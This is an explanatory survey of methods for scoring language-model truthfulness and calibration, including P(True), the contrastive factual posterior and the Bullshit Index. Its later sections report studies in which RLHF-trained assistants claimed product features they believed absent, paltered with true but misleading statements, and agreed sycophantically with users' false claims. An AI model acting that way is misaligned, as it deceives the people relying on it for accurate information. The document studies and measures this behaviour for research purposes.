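2. Divide the matrix by the number of responses, n, so that its eigenvalues (numbers that describe how the similarity is distributed) add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues and raise e to that power.

The Vendi score is 1 if all n responses are identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two responses with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and the score is 1.38.

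*Know Thy Reasoner* found that incorrect responses accounted for much of the diversity, and that in base models they were consistently more diverse than correct ones. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' original hypothesis that made-up answers vary more. But the number of responses in each set affects the comparison, because a set's Vendi score can't exceed that number. Two wrong responses can score at most 2, while eight correct ones can score up to 8. The score is also based on the similarity of complete responses, so responses that reach the same answer through different reasoning can count as different.

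*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) rates responses by a base model's probabilities instead of by correctness. It places several responses one after another in the base model's input and measures how surprising the last one is given the others, in bits per byte. It averages over different orders so that the result doesn't depend on which response comes last. Random text would score highest on surprise alone, because earlier noise doesn't help predict later noise. The measure therefore multiplies the surprise by a coherence term, which is close to 0 if the base model assigns the individual responses low probability.

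The base model can assign high probability to a fluent misconception, so false answers can raise this score as much as true ones. Kadavath and colleagues had tried a simpler version, putting 30 sampled answers into one input and measuring how predictable the text was. Like their entropy measure, it got worse on HumanEval as models grew, probably because larger models wrote more varied correct programs.

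Even with a perfect grader, entropy among true answers would be a poor truthfulness score. A model that puts all its probability on a single true answer has m × H(true) = 0, the same as a model that puts it all on a false one. In the illustration, H(true) is ln 2 in both rows, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.14 comes entirely from m. A simpler measure of truthfulness is m itself, which MC2 approximates with a fixed list of answers. Entropy among true answers is useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a model can offer several correct solutions to an open-ended problem.

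## Scores that compare two likelihoods: P(True), surprisingly likely answers and the contrastive factual posterior

A common or fluent sentence gets a high probability whether or not it is true. A model may give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a higher probability than a correct sentence about the melting point of hafnium, because people seldom write about hafnium. Dividing by length or grouping answers by meaning doesn't remove this effect.

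Another approach compares two probabilities that familiar wording affects about equally, so most of its effect cancels out. P(True) compares a model's probabilities of labelling an answer "True" and "False". Surprisingly likely answers are much more probable with the question than without it. The contrastive factual posterior compares the probability of a claim after the words "factually true" with its probability after "factually false".

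### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge proposed answers. The input contains a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its reply. Because the proposed answer is part of the input, the score doesn't include the probability of generating it, and a rare but correct name can get a high P(True).

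They first tried this on answers written by people, pairing the correct answer to each multiple-choice question with a random wrong one. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

Models were worse at judging their own answers, which is unsurprising because a model's wrong answers are ones it already treats as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 0.5. It still separated correct answers from wrong ones, but its calibration was poor. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration, not the AUROC.

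Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. This helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on math word problems and programming. The samples show which answers recur, which gives the model some of the information that semantic entropy measures. For the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general.

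Kadavath and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from "what humans say", so P(True) can be high for a common misconception.

The normalized form of P(True) divides by the total for the two options:

normalized P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

Dividing P(True) by the total probability of "True" and "False" matters when a model gives some probability to other replies, such as "Yes" or "This". Suppose it gives "True" 0.30 and "False" 0.20 for one claim, and 0.40 and 0.50 for another. Plain P(True) ranks the second claim higher, although the model gives "False" more probability than "True" for that claim. The normalized scores are 0.60 and 0.44, so the first claim ranks higher.

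In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested both forms on true and false statements in eight languages. Normalizing raised the mean AUROC from 0.591 to 0.694 and lowered the ECE from 0.339 to 0.206. They credit the normalized form to Heo and colleagues (2025).

### Surprisingly likely answers

Researchers face a related problem when they pay people for reports that nobody can check. If people are paid whenever their report matches someone else's, they earn the most by all giving the same answer. *Peer-prediction mechanisms* are payment rules designed to prevent this. One of them, the Peer Truth Serum, divides the payment for a match by how common that answer is in similar cases.

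Suppose people are measuring air pollution, and 80% of reports from similar places are "low" while 5% are "very high". Someone whose report matches another person's earns 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 if both reported "low" and 1 / 0.05 = 20 if both reported "very high". If someone measures "very high" and thinks there is a 30% chance that the other person will report the same, they can expect to earn 0.30 × 20 = 6 by reporting "very high", but at most 0.70 × 1.25 = 0.875 by reporting "low".

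Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, applies the same idea to a single model by treating the passages in its training text as the crowd's reports. The score of a response r to a question q is

τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

The denominator is a baseline, the probability of the response after only a question mark. In Goel's example, the question is which Dutch city has the headquarters of the government. The correct answer is The Hague, but Amsterdam is larger and better known. Suppose a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 0.5 and The Hague 0.3, with baselines of 0.02 and 0.001. The ratio is 25 for Amsterdam and 300 for The Hague, so The Hague ranks higher.

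The proofs behind peer prediction assume that people make their own observations and respond to rewards. Goel acknowledges that these proofs don't apply directly to a language model, so only experiments can show whether the ratio favors true answers.

### The link to mutual information

The logarithm of such a ratio is the *pointwise mutual information* between question and answer. Its average over many question-answer pairs is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the question reduces uncertainty about the answer. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used this form to test which of two responses a model prefers:

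I(a, q) = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

They applied it to about 200 comparisons they had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The responses differed greatly in length, which would have distorted a comparison of plain probabilities. An extra token lowers both P(a | q) and P(a), so much of the effect of length cancels out.

Askell and colleagues calculated TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores using mutual information as well as the official summed log-probabilities. The two methods showed similar trends with model size but gave very different scores. Holtzman and colleagues had used a similar ratio for another purpose, to correct for competition for probability between different wordings of the same answer.

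Bayes' rule gives another way to read the score. If P(a) is the answer's average probability over all questions, then

P(a | q) / P(a) = P(q | a) / P(q)

P(q) is the same for every answer to a given question, so the score ranks answers by how probable they make that question. "The Hague" suggests a question about government or international courts much more strongly than "Amsterdam" does. This measures relevance, and a false answer can be just as relevant as a true one.

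### Gains and failures on TruthfulQA

Goel tested the ratio on seven base models by having each method select one of TruthfulQA's reference answers. Any true answer counted as correct, unlike in MC1.

| Accuracy by selection method | Highest probability | Highest per-token probability | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
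| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The largest gain over plain probability was 24 percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most of that gain seems to come from removing the effect of length, because for that model the ratio was only 4 points better than per-token probability. Length can't explain the gains for GPT-2, where dividing by the number of tokens made almost no difference.

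On average, 3.47 of a question's 7.6 answers are true, so random guessing would be right about 46% of the time. Plain probability did worse than guessing, as one would expect on questions about misconceptions, and the ratio did 4 to 13 points better. With the ratio, accuracy also no longer declined with size among the GPT-2 models.

Goel also tried subtracting the baseline instead of dividing by it. This gave about the same results as plain probability, because the baseline of a whole sentence is usually tiny compared with the sentence's probability after the question.

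With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the ratio improved accuracy in 28 of the benchmark's 38 categories, lowered it in seven and left three unchanged. These are some of the largest changes:

| Category | Highest probability | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion: People | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Confusion: Places | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Misconceptions | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Indexical Error: Time | 0.44 | 0.06 |
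| Politics | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Logical Falsehood | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Misinformation | 0.75 | 0.08 |

In many of the categories that got worse, the correct answer is "I have no comment". The Bayes' rule form explains why the ratio fails there. This reply fits almost any question, so it doesn't help identify which one was asked, and a specific false answer easily gets a higher ratio. The ratio is therefore poorly suited to rewarding a model for admitting ignorance.

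The Logical Falsehood category has questions such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?". The answer "No, all real numbers are not real numbers" is improbable after the question, but its baseline probability may be even lower. Goel suggests requiring a minimum probability or ratio before selecting an answer, though this minimum would need tuning for different tasks.

The benchmark may account for some of the gain. Goel also tried selecting the answer with the lowest baseline probability from the k most probable answers. As k grows, the question has almost no effect on the choice. In another version of the paper, Goel reports up to 66% accuracy for this method, compared with 59% for the ratio. Unusual wording is therefore a sign of truth on TruthfulQA, and the ratio favors unusual wording because it divides by the baseline.

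Goel also tried the ratio on two tests that don't focus on misconceptions. In StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending to a short story, the ratio scored 5 to 9 points higher than plain probability for all seven models. In COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect, the change was between −1 and +4 points. The method therefore does more than reverse a model's choices. But these tests measure plausibility, so they don't show that the ratio identifies true answers outside TruthfulQA.

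### Deriving the contrastive factual posterior

Srey and colleagues compare two likelihoods of the same claim. They start from the quantity a user would want, the probability that a claim y is true. Bayes' rule gives

P(true | y) = P(y | true) P(true) / [P(y | true) P(true) + P(y | false) P(false)]

P(y | true) is the chance of getting this particular claim from a source that produces only true ones. P(true) is the *prior*, the share of claims that are true overall. Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

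P(true | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E + α)))

where E = ln [P(y | true) / P(y | false)] and α = ln [P(true) / P(false)]. E is the evidence from the claim itself, and α is 0 if true and false claims are equally common.

Nobody has access to P(y | true) or P(y | false), so a language model has to supply substitutes:

1. Put "The following statement is factually true:" before the claim, and record the log-probability of the claim's tokens.
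2. Do the same with "The following statement is factually false:".
3. Divide both log-probabilities by the number of tokens, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Repeat with four other wordings of the two introductions, and average the five differences. Srey and colleagues call the result *contrastive factual evidence* (CFE).
5. Put it into the formula in place of E, normally with α = 0. This gives the *contrastive factual posterior* (CFP).

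For example, suppose the average log-probability per token is −2.10 after the "true" introductions and −2.45 after the "false" ones. The difference is 0.35, and the CFP is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.35)) = 0.59.

Bayes' rule, however, applies to the probability of the whole claim, not to an average per token. If this claim had ten tokens, the full difference would be 3.5 and the posterior would be 0.97. Srey and colleagues describe the length-normalized version as an approximation. Normalizing keeps long claims from getting extreme scores just because they are long, but it also pulls most scores towards 0.5.

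### Why shared errors cancel

Suppose the claim contains a rare chemical name that lowers its average log-probability by 0.80 under both conditions. The two values become −2.90 and −3.25, but their difference is still 0.35. A score based on only one of these likelihoods would make the claim look much less probable.

Srey and colleagues turn this into a bound on calibration error. Call the errors in the two log-likelihoods ε₁ and ε₀, so that the error in their difference is ε₁ − ε₀. If both have the same mean and the same standard deviation s, and their correlation is ρ, this difference has a variance of 2s²(1 − ρ). The posterior never changes by more than a quarter of the change in the evidence. If the prior is also correct, it follows that

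calibration error ≤ s√(1 − ρ) / (2√2)

The calibration error here is a root-mean-square version of ECE. With s = 0.4, the bound is 0.14 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.045 if their correlation is 0.9. The bound falls to 0 as the correlation approaches 1.

A high correlation between the errors in the two likelihoods is plausible because the same model scores the same words both times. But measuring that correlation directly requires knowing the true likelihoods, and errors that affect only one condition don't cancel. For example, people who introduce a statement as false often follow with a famous myth, so the "false" introduction could raise the probability of famous myths much more than that of obscure falsehoods.

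An ablation test supports comparing the two likelihoods. The difference between them had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.631 for the likelihood after the "true" introductions alone and 0.603 for the likelihood after the "false" ones alone. Using one pair of introductions instead of five lowered the AUROC of the difference to 0.673, while dividing by length hardly changed it.

### How the posterior compares with other scores

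Srey and colleagues compared CFP with nine other scores on 48,680 short statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts. Each statement appears in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The team tested base and instruction-trained versions of 12 Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Mean over eight languages | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
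|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.129 | 0.264 | 0.567 |
| Energy (computed from the logits) | 0.151 | 0.273 | 0.552 |
| Entropy | 0.315 | 0.348 | 0.556 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.144 | 0.269 | 0.564 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.644 |
| P(True) | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| Normalized P(True) | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
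| Gen-Z | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.605 |
| CFP | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |

CFP had the lowest mean ECE and Brier score. Its AUROC was practically the same as that of normalized P(True), since the gap of 0.005 is smaller than the standard error of about 0.014.

Some of the calibration results are hard to compare. Energy, both kinds of entropy, negative log-likelihood and perplexity aren't probabilities, so Srey and colleagues rescaled each linearly to run from 0 to 1. The ECE of these scores depends heavily on the rescaling. For example, negative log-likelihood and perplexity have the same mean AUROC but very different ECEs. Gen-Z also compares a "true" and a "false" condition, but it outputs only a verdict, so its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate.

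The near tie with normalized P(True) is an average over three settings with quite different results:

| Setting | AUROC, normalized P(True) | AUROC, CFP | ECE, normalized P(True) | ECE, CFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.782 | 0.736 | 0.182 | 0.140 |
| Instruction-trained, plain text | 0.751 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.117 |
| Instruction-trained, chat format | 0.550 | 0.652 | 0.239 | 0.088 |

Normalized P(True) ranked claims better than CFP in plain text, but it was not much better than guessing in the chat format. CFP also got worse in the chat format, but by less. The larger drop for normalized P(True) fits Srey and colleagues' argument that P(True) depends on whether the model can express what it knows through a particular question format. In these tests, normalized P(True) would be the better way to rank claims for someone who can use plain text.

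### How a score can be calibrated and nearly useless

CFP's low average ECE comes mainly from Hindi and Thai. In the other six languages, maximum sequence probability had a lower ECE.

| Language | ECE, maximum sequence probability | ECE, CFP | Brier score, CFP | AUROC, CFP | AUROC, normalized P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.123 | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.778 | 0.744 |
| Spanish | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.238 | 0.731 | 0.720 |
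| French | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.240 | 0.714 | 0.708 |
| German | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.240 | 0.708 | 0.707 |
| Italian | 0.115 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.701 | 0.709 |
| Portuguese | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Thai | 0.171 | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.601 | 0.628 |
| Hindi | 0.171 | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.581 | 0.640 |

CFP has its best ECE in the two languages where it is worst at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Its Brier scores in those languages are barely better than 0.25, the score for giving every claim a confidence of 0.5.

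Suppose half of 100 claims are true. A score gives 0.52 to 50 of the claims, of which 28 are true, and 0.48 to the other 50, of which 22 are true. Its ECE is only 0.04, but its AUROC is 0.56 and its Brier score is 0.248. Checking the 50 claims with the lower score would find 28 false ones, while checking 50 at random would find about 25. A rule that accepted only claims scored above 0.9 would accept none.

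English probably has the opposite problem. CFP ranks English claims fairly well, but dividing by length keeps its values close to 0.5, so they likely understate how reliable the ranking is. This would explain why English has both the highest AUROC and the highest ECE.

Srey and colleagues attribute the weak results in Hindi and Thai to the models, since all the scores did poorly there. The models can't be the whole explanation, because normalized P(True) had a higher AUROC than CFP in both languages, by 0.06 in Hindi.

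### When most claims are false

Setting α = 0 in CFP means assuming that half of all claims are true, which was roughly correct for the main test. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90%, the ECE rose from about 0.1 to about 0.4 in the most extreme case. When they set α to match the actual share, the ECE fell to as low as 0.04.

The correction can be large. If 90% of claims are false, α is ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20, and the claim with a CFP of 0.59 drops to 0.14. The correction doesn't change the ranking of claims, so the AUROC stays the same. People often don't know what share of a model's claims is false, so CFP is safer for ranking claims than for estimating the probability that a claim is true.

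### Transferring the evidence between languages

Srey and colleagues also tested whether a model's stronger English evidence could improve its scores in other languages. They trained Qwen-3.5-4B to move the CFE of a Hindi claim towards that of its English translation, using translations but no truth labels. On new claims about the same topics, the AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English. In German, it rose from 0.850 to 0.874.

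Training the model instead to match both English likelihoods separately left the AUROC at 0.571 in Hindi and lowered it to 0.759 in German. This is further evidence that the useful information is in the difference between the likelihoods, while their overall level mostly reflects the language and wording.

The training also affected the model's Hindi biographies of 50 people, in which the share of claims that another model judged correct rose from 27.5% to 32.9%. Matching both likelihoods had a similar effect (32.4%), but the biographies then contained an average of 8.3 claims instead of 11.7. The judge agreed with human annotators on 83% of a sample of 71 Hindi claims, so a gain of about five points on 50 biographies is only tentative evidence that the model became more truthful.

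## The Bullshit Index: whether a model's claims depend on its beliefs

P(True) and the contrastive factual posterior estimate whether a claim is true, but they can't show whether what a model tells a user matches its probabilities. A shopping assistant may assign 95% probability to a television lacking a feature and still tell the customer that the television has it. The Bullshit Index measures honesty, meaning how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs over many statements, so it doesn't require an answer key.

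### Frankfurt's definition

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, distinguishes bullshit from lying. Liars care about the truth because they want to hide it, while bullshitters want to affect their audience and don't care whether what they say is true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a motive guides bullshitters' speech, so it isn't random, but that motive has nothing to do with how things really are. A salesperson who praises every product, good or bad, fits this description.

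Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied the idea to language models. They call text produced without concern for the truth *soft bullshit*, and call it *hard bullshit* if the speaker also tries to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that the output of models like ChatGPT is at least soft bullshit. Their argument is conceptual. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a numerical measure of this indifference to truth.

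### How the index works

The index requires two values for each statement. The belief p is the probability the model places on the statement being true, and the claim y is 1 if the model tells the user it is true and 0 if the model says it is false. The Bullshit Index (BI) is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the *point-biserial correlation*, the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables can only be 0 or 1:

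r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Liang and colleagues measure p by asking the model a multiple-choice question. In their shopping scenarios, the question is whether a product has a certain feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and they calculate p from the probability of the first token of the reply. The method is close to P(True), except that the model judges a fact about its situation instead of a proposed answer.

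The value of y comes from the model's reply to a customer, written in its own words. A second language model classifies what the reply says about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. The formula allows only two kinds of claim, so anyone using the index has to leave out uncertain replies or count them as positive or negative, and this choice can change the result.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of 0.354.

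| Claims | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The first model's claims match its beliefs and the second's always contradict them, but both have an index of 0.01 because the formula ignores the sign of r. This is deliberate, since a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as much as an honest model's do. Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to tell the two apart, so a low index doesn't show whether a model is honest unless r is reported with it.

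A low index also doesn't mean that the claims are true, since an honest mistake such as "Sydney" lowers it too.

### When a model always says "true"

If a model claims that all four statements are true, there is no μ₀ and the index is undefined. This happens both with a salesperson who praises everything, a clear case of Frankfurt's bullshitter, and with an honest model that happens to be asked only about statements it believes.

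The index is defined but hard to interpret when a model almost always says "true". If the model in the example denies only the statement it believes least, r is 0.65 and the index is 0.35, even though using belief to predict the claims would give an AUROC of 1. If a model has a belief of 0.9 in 50 statements and 0.1 in another 50, and denies only five, all of which it believes are false, its index is 0.77. Denying five statements at random would give an index close to 1 on average, which isn't much higher.

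*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) describes the same problem in yes/no confidence judgments. Two models can agree perfectly on which questions are hard, yet their answers can have a very low correlation because one model answers "yes" much more often. The paper instead uses the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous quantity underlies each set of yes/no answers and estimates the correlation between those quantities. The biserial correlation does the same when only one of the variables is yes/no, so it could replace the point-biserial correlation in the index.

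### What training on human feedback changed

Liang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 scenarios in which a customer asks an assistant about three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a full or partial list of features.

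One experiment used three versions of each scenario. In these versions, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
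| Not specified | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the information Llama-3-8b had and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 0.278 to 0.334. On the original scenarios, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, with a 95% interval of 0.216 to 0.355.

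Liang and colleagues argue that the models made more false claims mainly because RLHF made them less committed to reporting the truth, rather than because it damaged their knowledge of the facts. They point out that the models claimed features more often even when their measured belief in those features was low.

Some or all of the rise in the index could come from the models making positive claims more often. If the three versions are equally common, Llama-3-8b's share of positive claims rose from 40% to 83%. With half the beliefs at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the lowest possible index would rise from 0.18 to 0.55, even if the model denied only features it believed were absent. The original scenarios have a different mix, so this is only a rough guide.

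Claiming a feature that the model believes is absent is still bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, so the finding holds despite this criticism. But it fits a strong bias towards "yes" better than complete indifference, since Llama-3-8b still claimed present features more often than absent ones after RLHF (97.8% against 67.9%).

### Whether other feedback training has the same effect

*The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that RLHF causes indifference to truth by design, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures truth. This is too general, because people who rate answers can reward accuracy when they can check it, and chat models do much better than base models on TruthfulQA. The Marketplace customers couldn't see the features, which gave the models an incentive to exaggerate. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggests simulating the outcome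 of a conversation before asking people for feedback, so that they know, for example, whether the product they bought had the feature.

Evidence from other models also suggests the effect depends on training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's false statement, fell about tenfold in the newer model. Between Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, it rose 3.6-fold after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones. In both pairs, the internal components that the paper links to sycophancy and lying hardly changed. This fits Liang and colleagues' view that training can change a model's statements more than its internal representations, but the paper didn't calculate the Bullshit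 Index.

### Misleading statements that the index misses

The index covers only explicit claims, so it misses *paltering*, or misleading people with literally true statements. For example, a financial assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini check responses for paltering, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") and unverified claims. In Marketplace, all four became more common after RLHF, and paltering (57.8%) and unverified claims (55.6%) increased the most.

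Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers estimated how much each tactic reduced the value customers got from their purchases, holding the other three constant. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before, 0.53 after).

These labels are more subjective than the index. When ten people judged each of 30 responses, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The o3-mini labels matched the majority judgment in 70% to 90% of cases.

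### The effect of chain-of-thought prompting

Liang and colleagues also built BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants with 100 different roles recommend products or give advice. They calculated the index for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o with the standard prompt, with chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason before it replies), and with a prompt that made the assistant serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests.

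| Bullshit Index | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.958 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.957 |

Neither prompt changed the index significantly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the index may have been too close to its maximum to show a difference. Chain-of-thought prompting did make GPT-4o-mini use more empty rhetoric (up 20.9%) and more paltering (up 11.5%).

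The reported figures also contain errors. The paper prints a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini with the standard prompt, which would give an index of 0.52 instead of the printed 0.952. All the correlations are ten times too large for the index values beside them. The discussion of the maximum suggests that the index values are correct. For each model, the p-values for the standard and chain-of-thought prompts are identical, which is unlikely if they come from separate tests.

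The test's design may explain the high values better than indifference does. Every scenario stated a negative fact, such as that a fund is risky, and the test recorded whether the assistant disclosed it. Since the scenario states the fact, the models probably put nearly all their probability on "Yes" when asked if they believed it. The correlation then depends on tiny differences in probability, such as between 0.98 and 0.99. If these differences are unrelated to disclosure, a model that discloses 95% of the negative facts would have about the same index as one that discloses 5%. The share of negative facts disclosed would be more informative here.

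### Whether the probability is a belief

Some critics reject the idea that a language model can have beliefs. Bergstrom and Ogbunu, for example, define machine bullshit by the intentions of a system's designers. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. Liang and colleagues reply that the relevant properties are a model's "effective belief" (how it internally represents reality) and its "effective intent" (the outcomes it prioritizes).

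If this reply is right, the index is meaningful only if the multiple-choice probability measures that internal representation. The more serious difficulty is that it may not. The probability depends on the format of the question. Normalized P(True), for example, gave near-random results in the chat format. The Marketplace question also offers only "yes" and "no", even when the assistant has no information about the feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and say the index currently works best for fairly simple assistant scenarios.

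Errors in measuring belief usually make a model look more indifferent to the truth than it is. Suppose a model's claims correlate at 0.99 with its beliefs, but the measured probabilities correlate at only 0.8 with those beliefs. If the errors are unrelated to the claims, the measured correlation is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79, and the index rises from 0.01 to 0.21. The change in the index after RLHF is more reliable than any single value, because both measurements used the same question. But the change would still be misleading if RLHF made the multiple-choice probabilities a worse measure of belief.

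*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to check whether a reported probability captures everything an agent knows that is relevant to its decision. If it does, the agent's actions should give no further information about the truth. The paper applies this test to probabilities that models state in words, but the same test would work for the index. If, among all the products for which the assistant's measured belief is 0.6, the assistant claims the feature more often for those that have it, then the assistant has information that the measured belief leaves out.

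Another check would be to calculate the index for a model known to be indifferent to the truth, but telling a model to bullshit may not produce one. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered four-option questions under instructions to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. Choosing at random would have given 25% accuracy, but every model's accuracy when told to bullshit differed significantly from that. The models also used more reasoning tokens than when telling the truth, although the researchers had expected fewer because a bullshitter doesn't need to keep track of the truth. Frankfurt's bullshitter has a motive and need not choose at random, so these results don't rule out indifference to the truth.

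## Tests against truth labels and calibration: when low entropy does not mean true

Suppose a model has learned the name of a country's prime minister, and an election then brings in someone else. The model's output distribution for the question "Who is the prime minister?" is the same before and after the change, but its answer is no longer true. Any score computed from that distribution alone, such as entropy or log-probability, is also unchanged.

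This limits every function of the output distribution, because a function can't give two results for the same input. Sampling more answers or grouping them by meaning doesn't help, since both only describe the same distribution more precisely.

A score can still be right most of the time if a concentrated distribution usually goes with a true answer, but how often it does depends on the questions. Suppose a model assigns a probability of at least 0.95 to its top answer on each of 100 trivia questions and 100 questions about popular misconceptions. It could get 92% of the trivia questions right but only 40% of the others, even though it was equally confident on both sets.

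### A bound on what an uninformative score can do

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of the problem. (This is a separate paper from the one on the contrastive factual posterior.) They prove that

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2c(1 − c)) )

where c is the share of answers that are correct and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, in nats. If half the answers are correct and the score carries 0.01 nats of information about which ones, the AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64.

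The proof has two steps. First, the AUROC can differ from 0.5 by at most the total variation distance between the scores of correct and wrong answers. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a score falls in any given set. Second, Pinsker's inequality shows that this distance must be small if the mutual information is small.

The bound doesn't hold in reverse. A score can be informative and still have an AUROC of 0.5, as can happen when wrong answers get either very high or very low scores and correct ones fall in between.

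Srey and colleagues also prove that token entropy can carry almost no information about correctness. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" or "Sydney" with probability 0.5 each and is certain of every other word. The entropy is 0.69 nats at the name and 0 everywhere else, whichever city the model names, so it can't distinguish the true answer from the false one. They then mix this artificial model with an arbitrary one and show that the information can be made as small as desired by making the arbitrary model's share small enough.

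This shows what is possible, but not how real models behave. To guarantee less than 0.01 nats by this method, the arbitrary model can make up only about 0.1% of the mixture. The artificial model's two answers also have high entropy, so a high-entropy warning would flag both. A model that is equally confident on two questions and wrong on one of them is more dangerous, and only experiments can show how common that is.

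### Learning what a score means

The remedy that Srey and colleagues propose, *truth anchoring*, uses labeled answers to learn how often an answer with a given score is correct:

1. Collect a model's answers to a set of questions, compute a score such as entropy for each, and label each answer correct or wrong.
2. Train a small neural network that takes the score as its only input and gives a probability of correctness. The main training objective is a proper scoring rule, so the ideal result is the actual share of correct answers at each score. A second objective rewards ranking correct answers above wrong ones.
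3. Apply the trained network to the scores of new answers.

They tested ten scores on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. These are the averages over the ten scores for one of the models, Ministral-3-8B:

| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| PopQA (less famous people and things) | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

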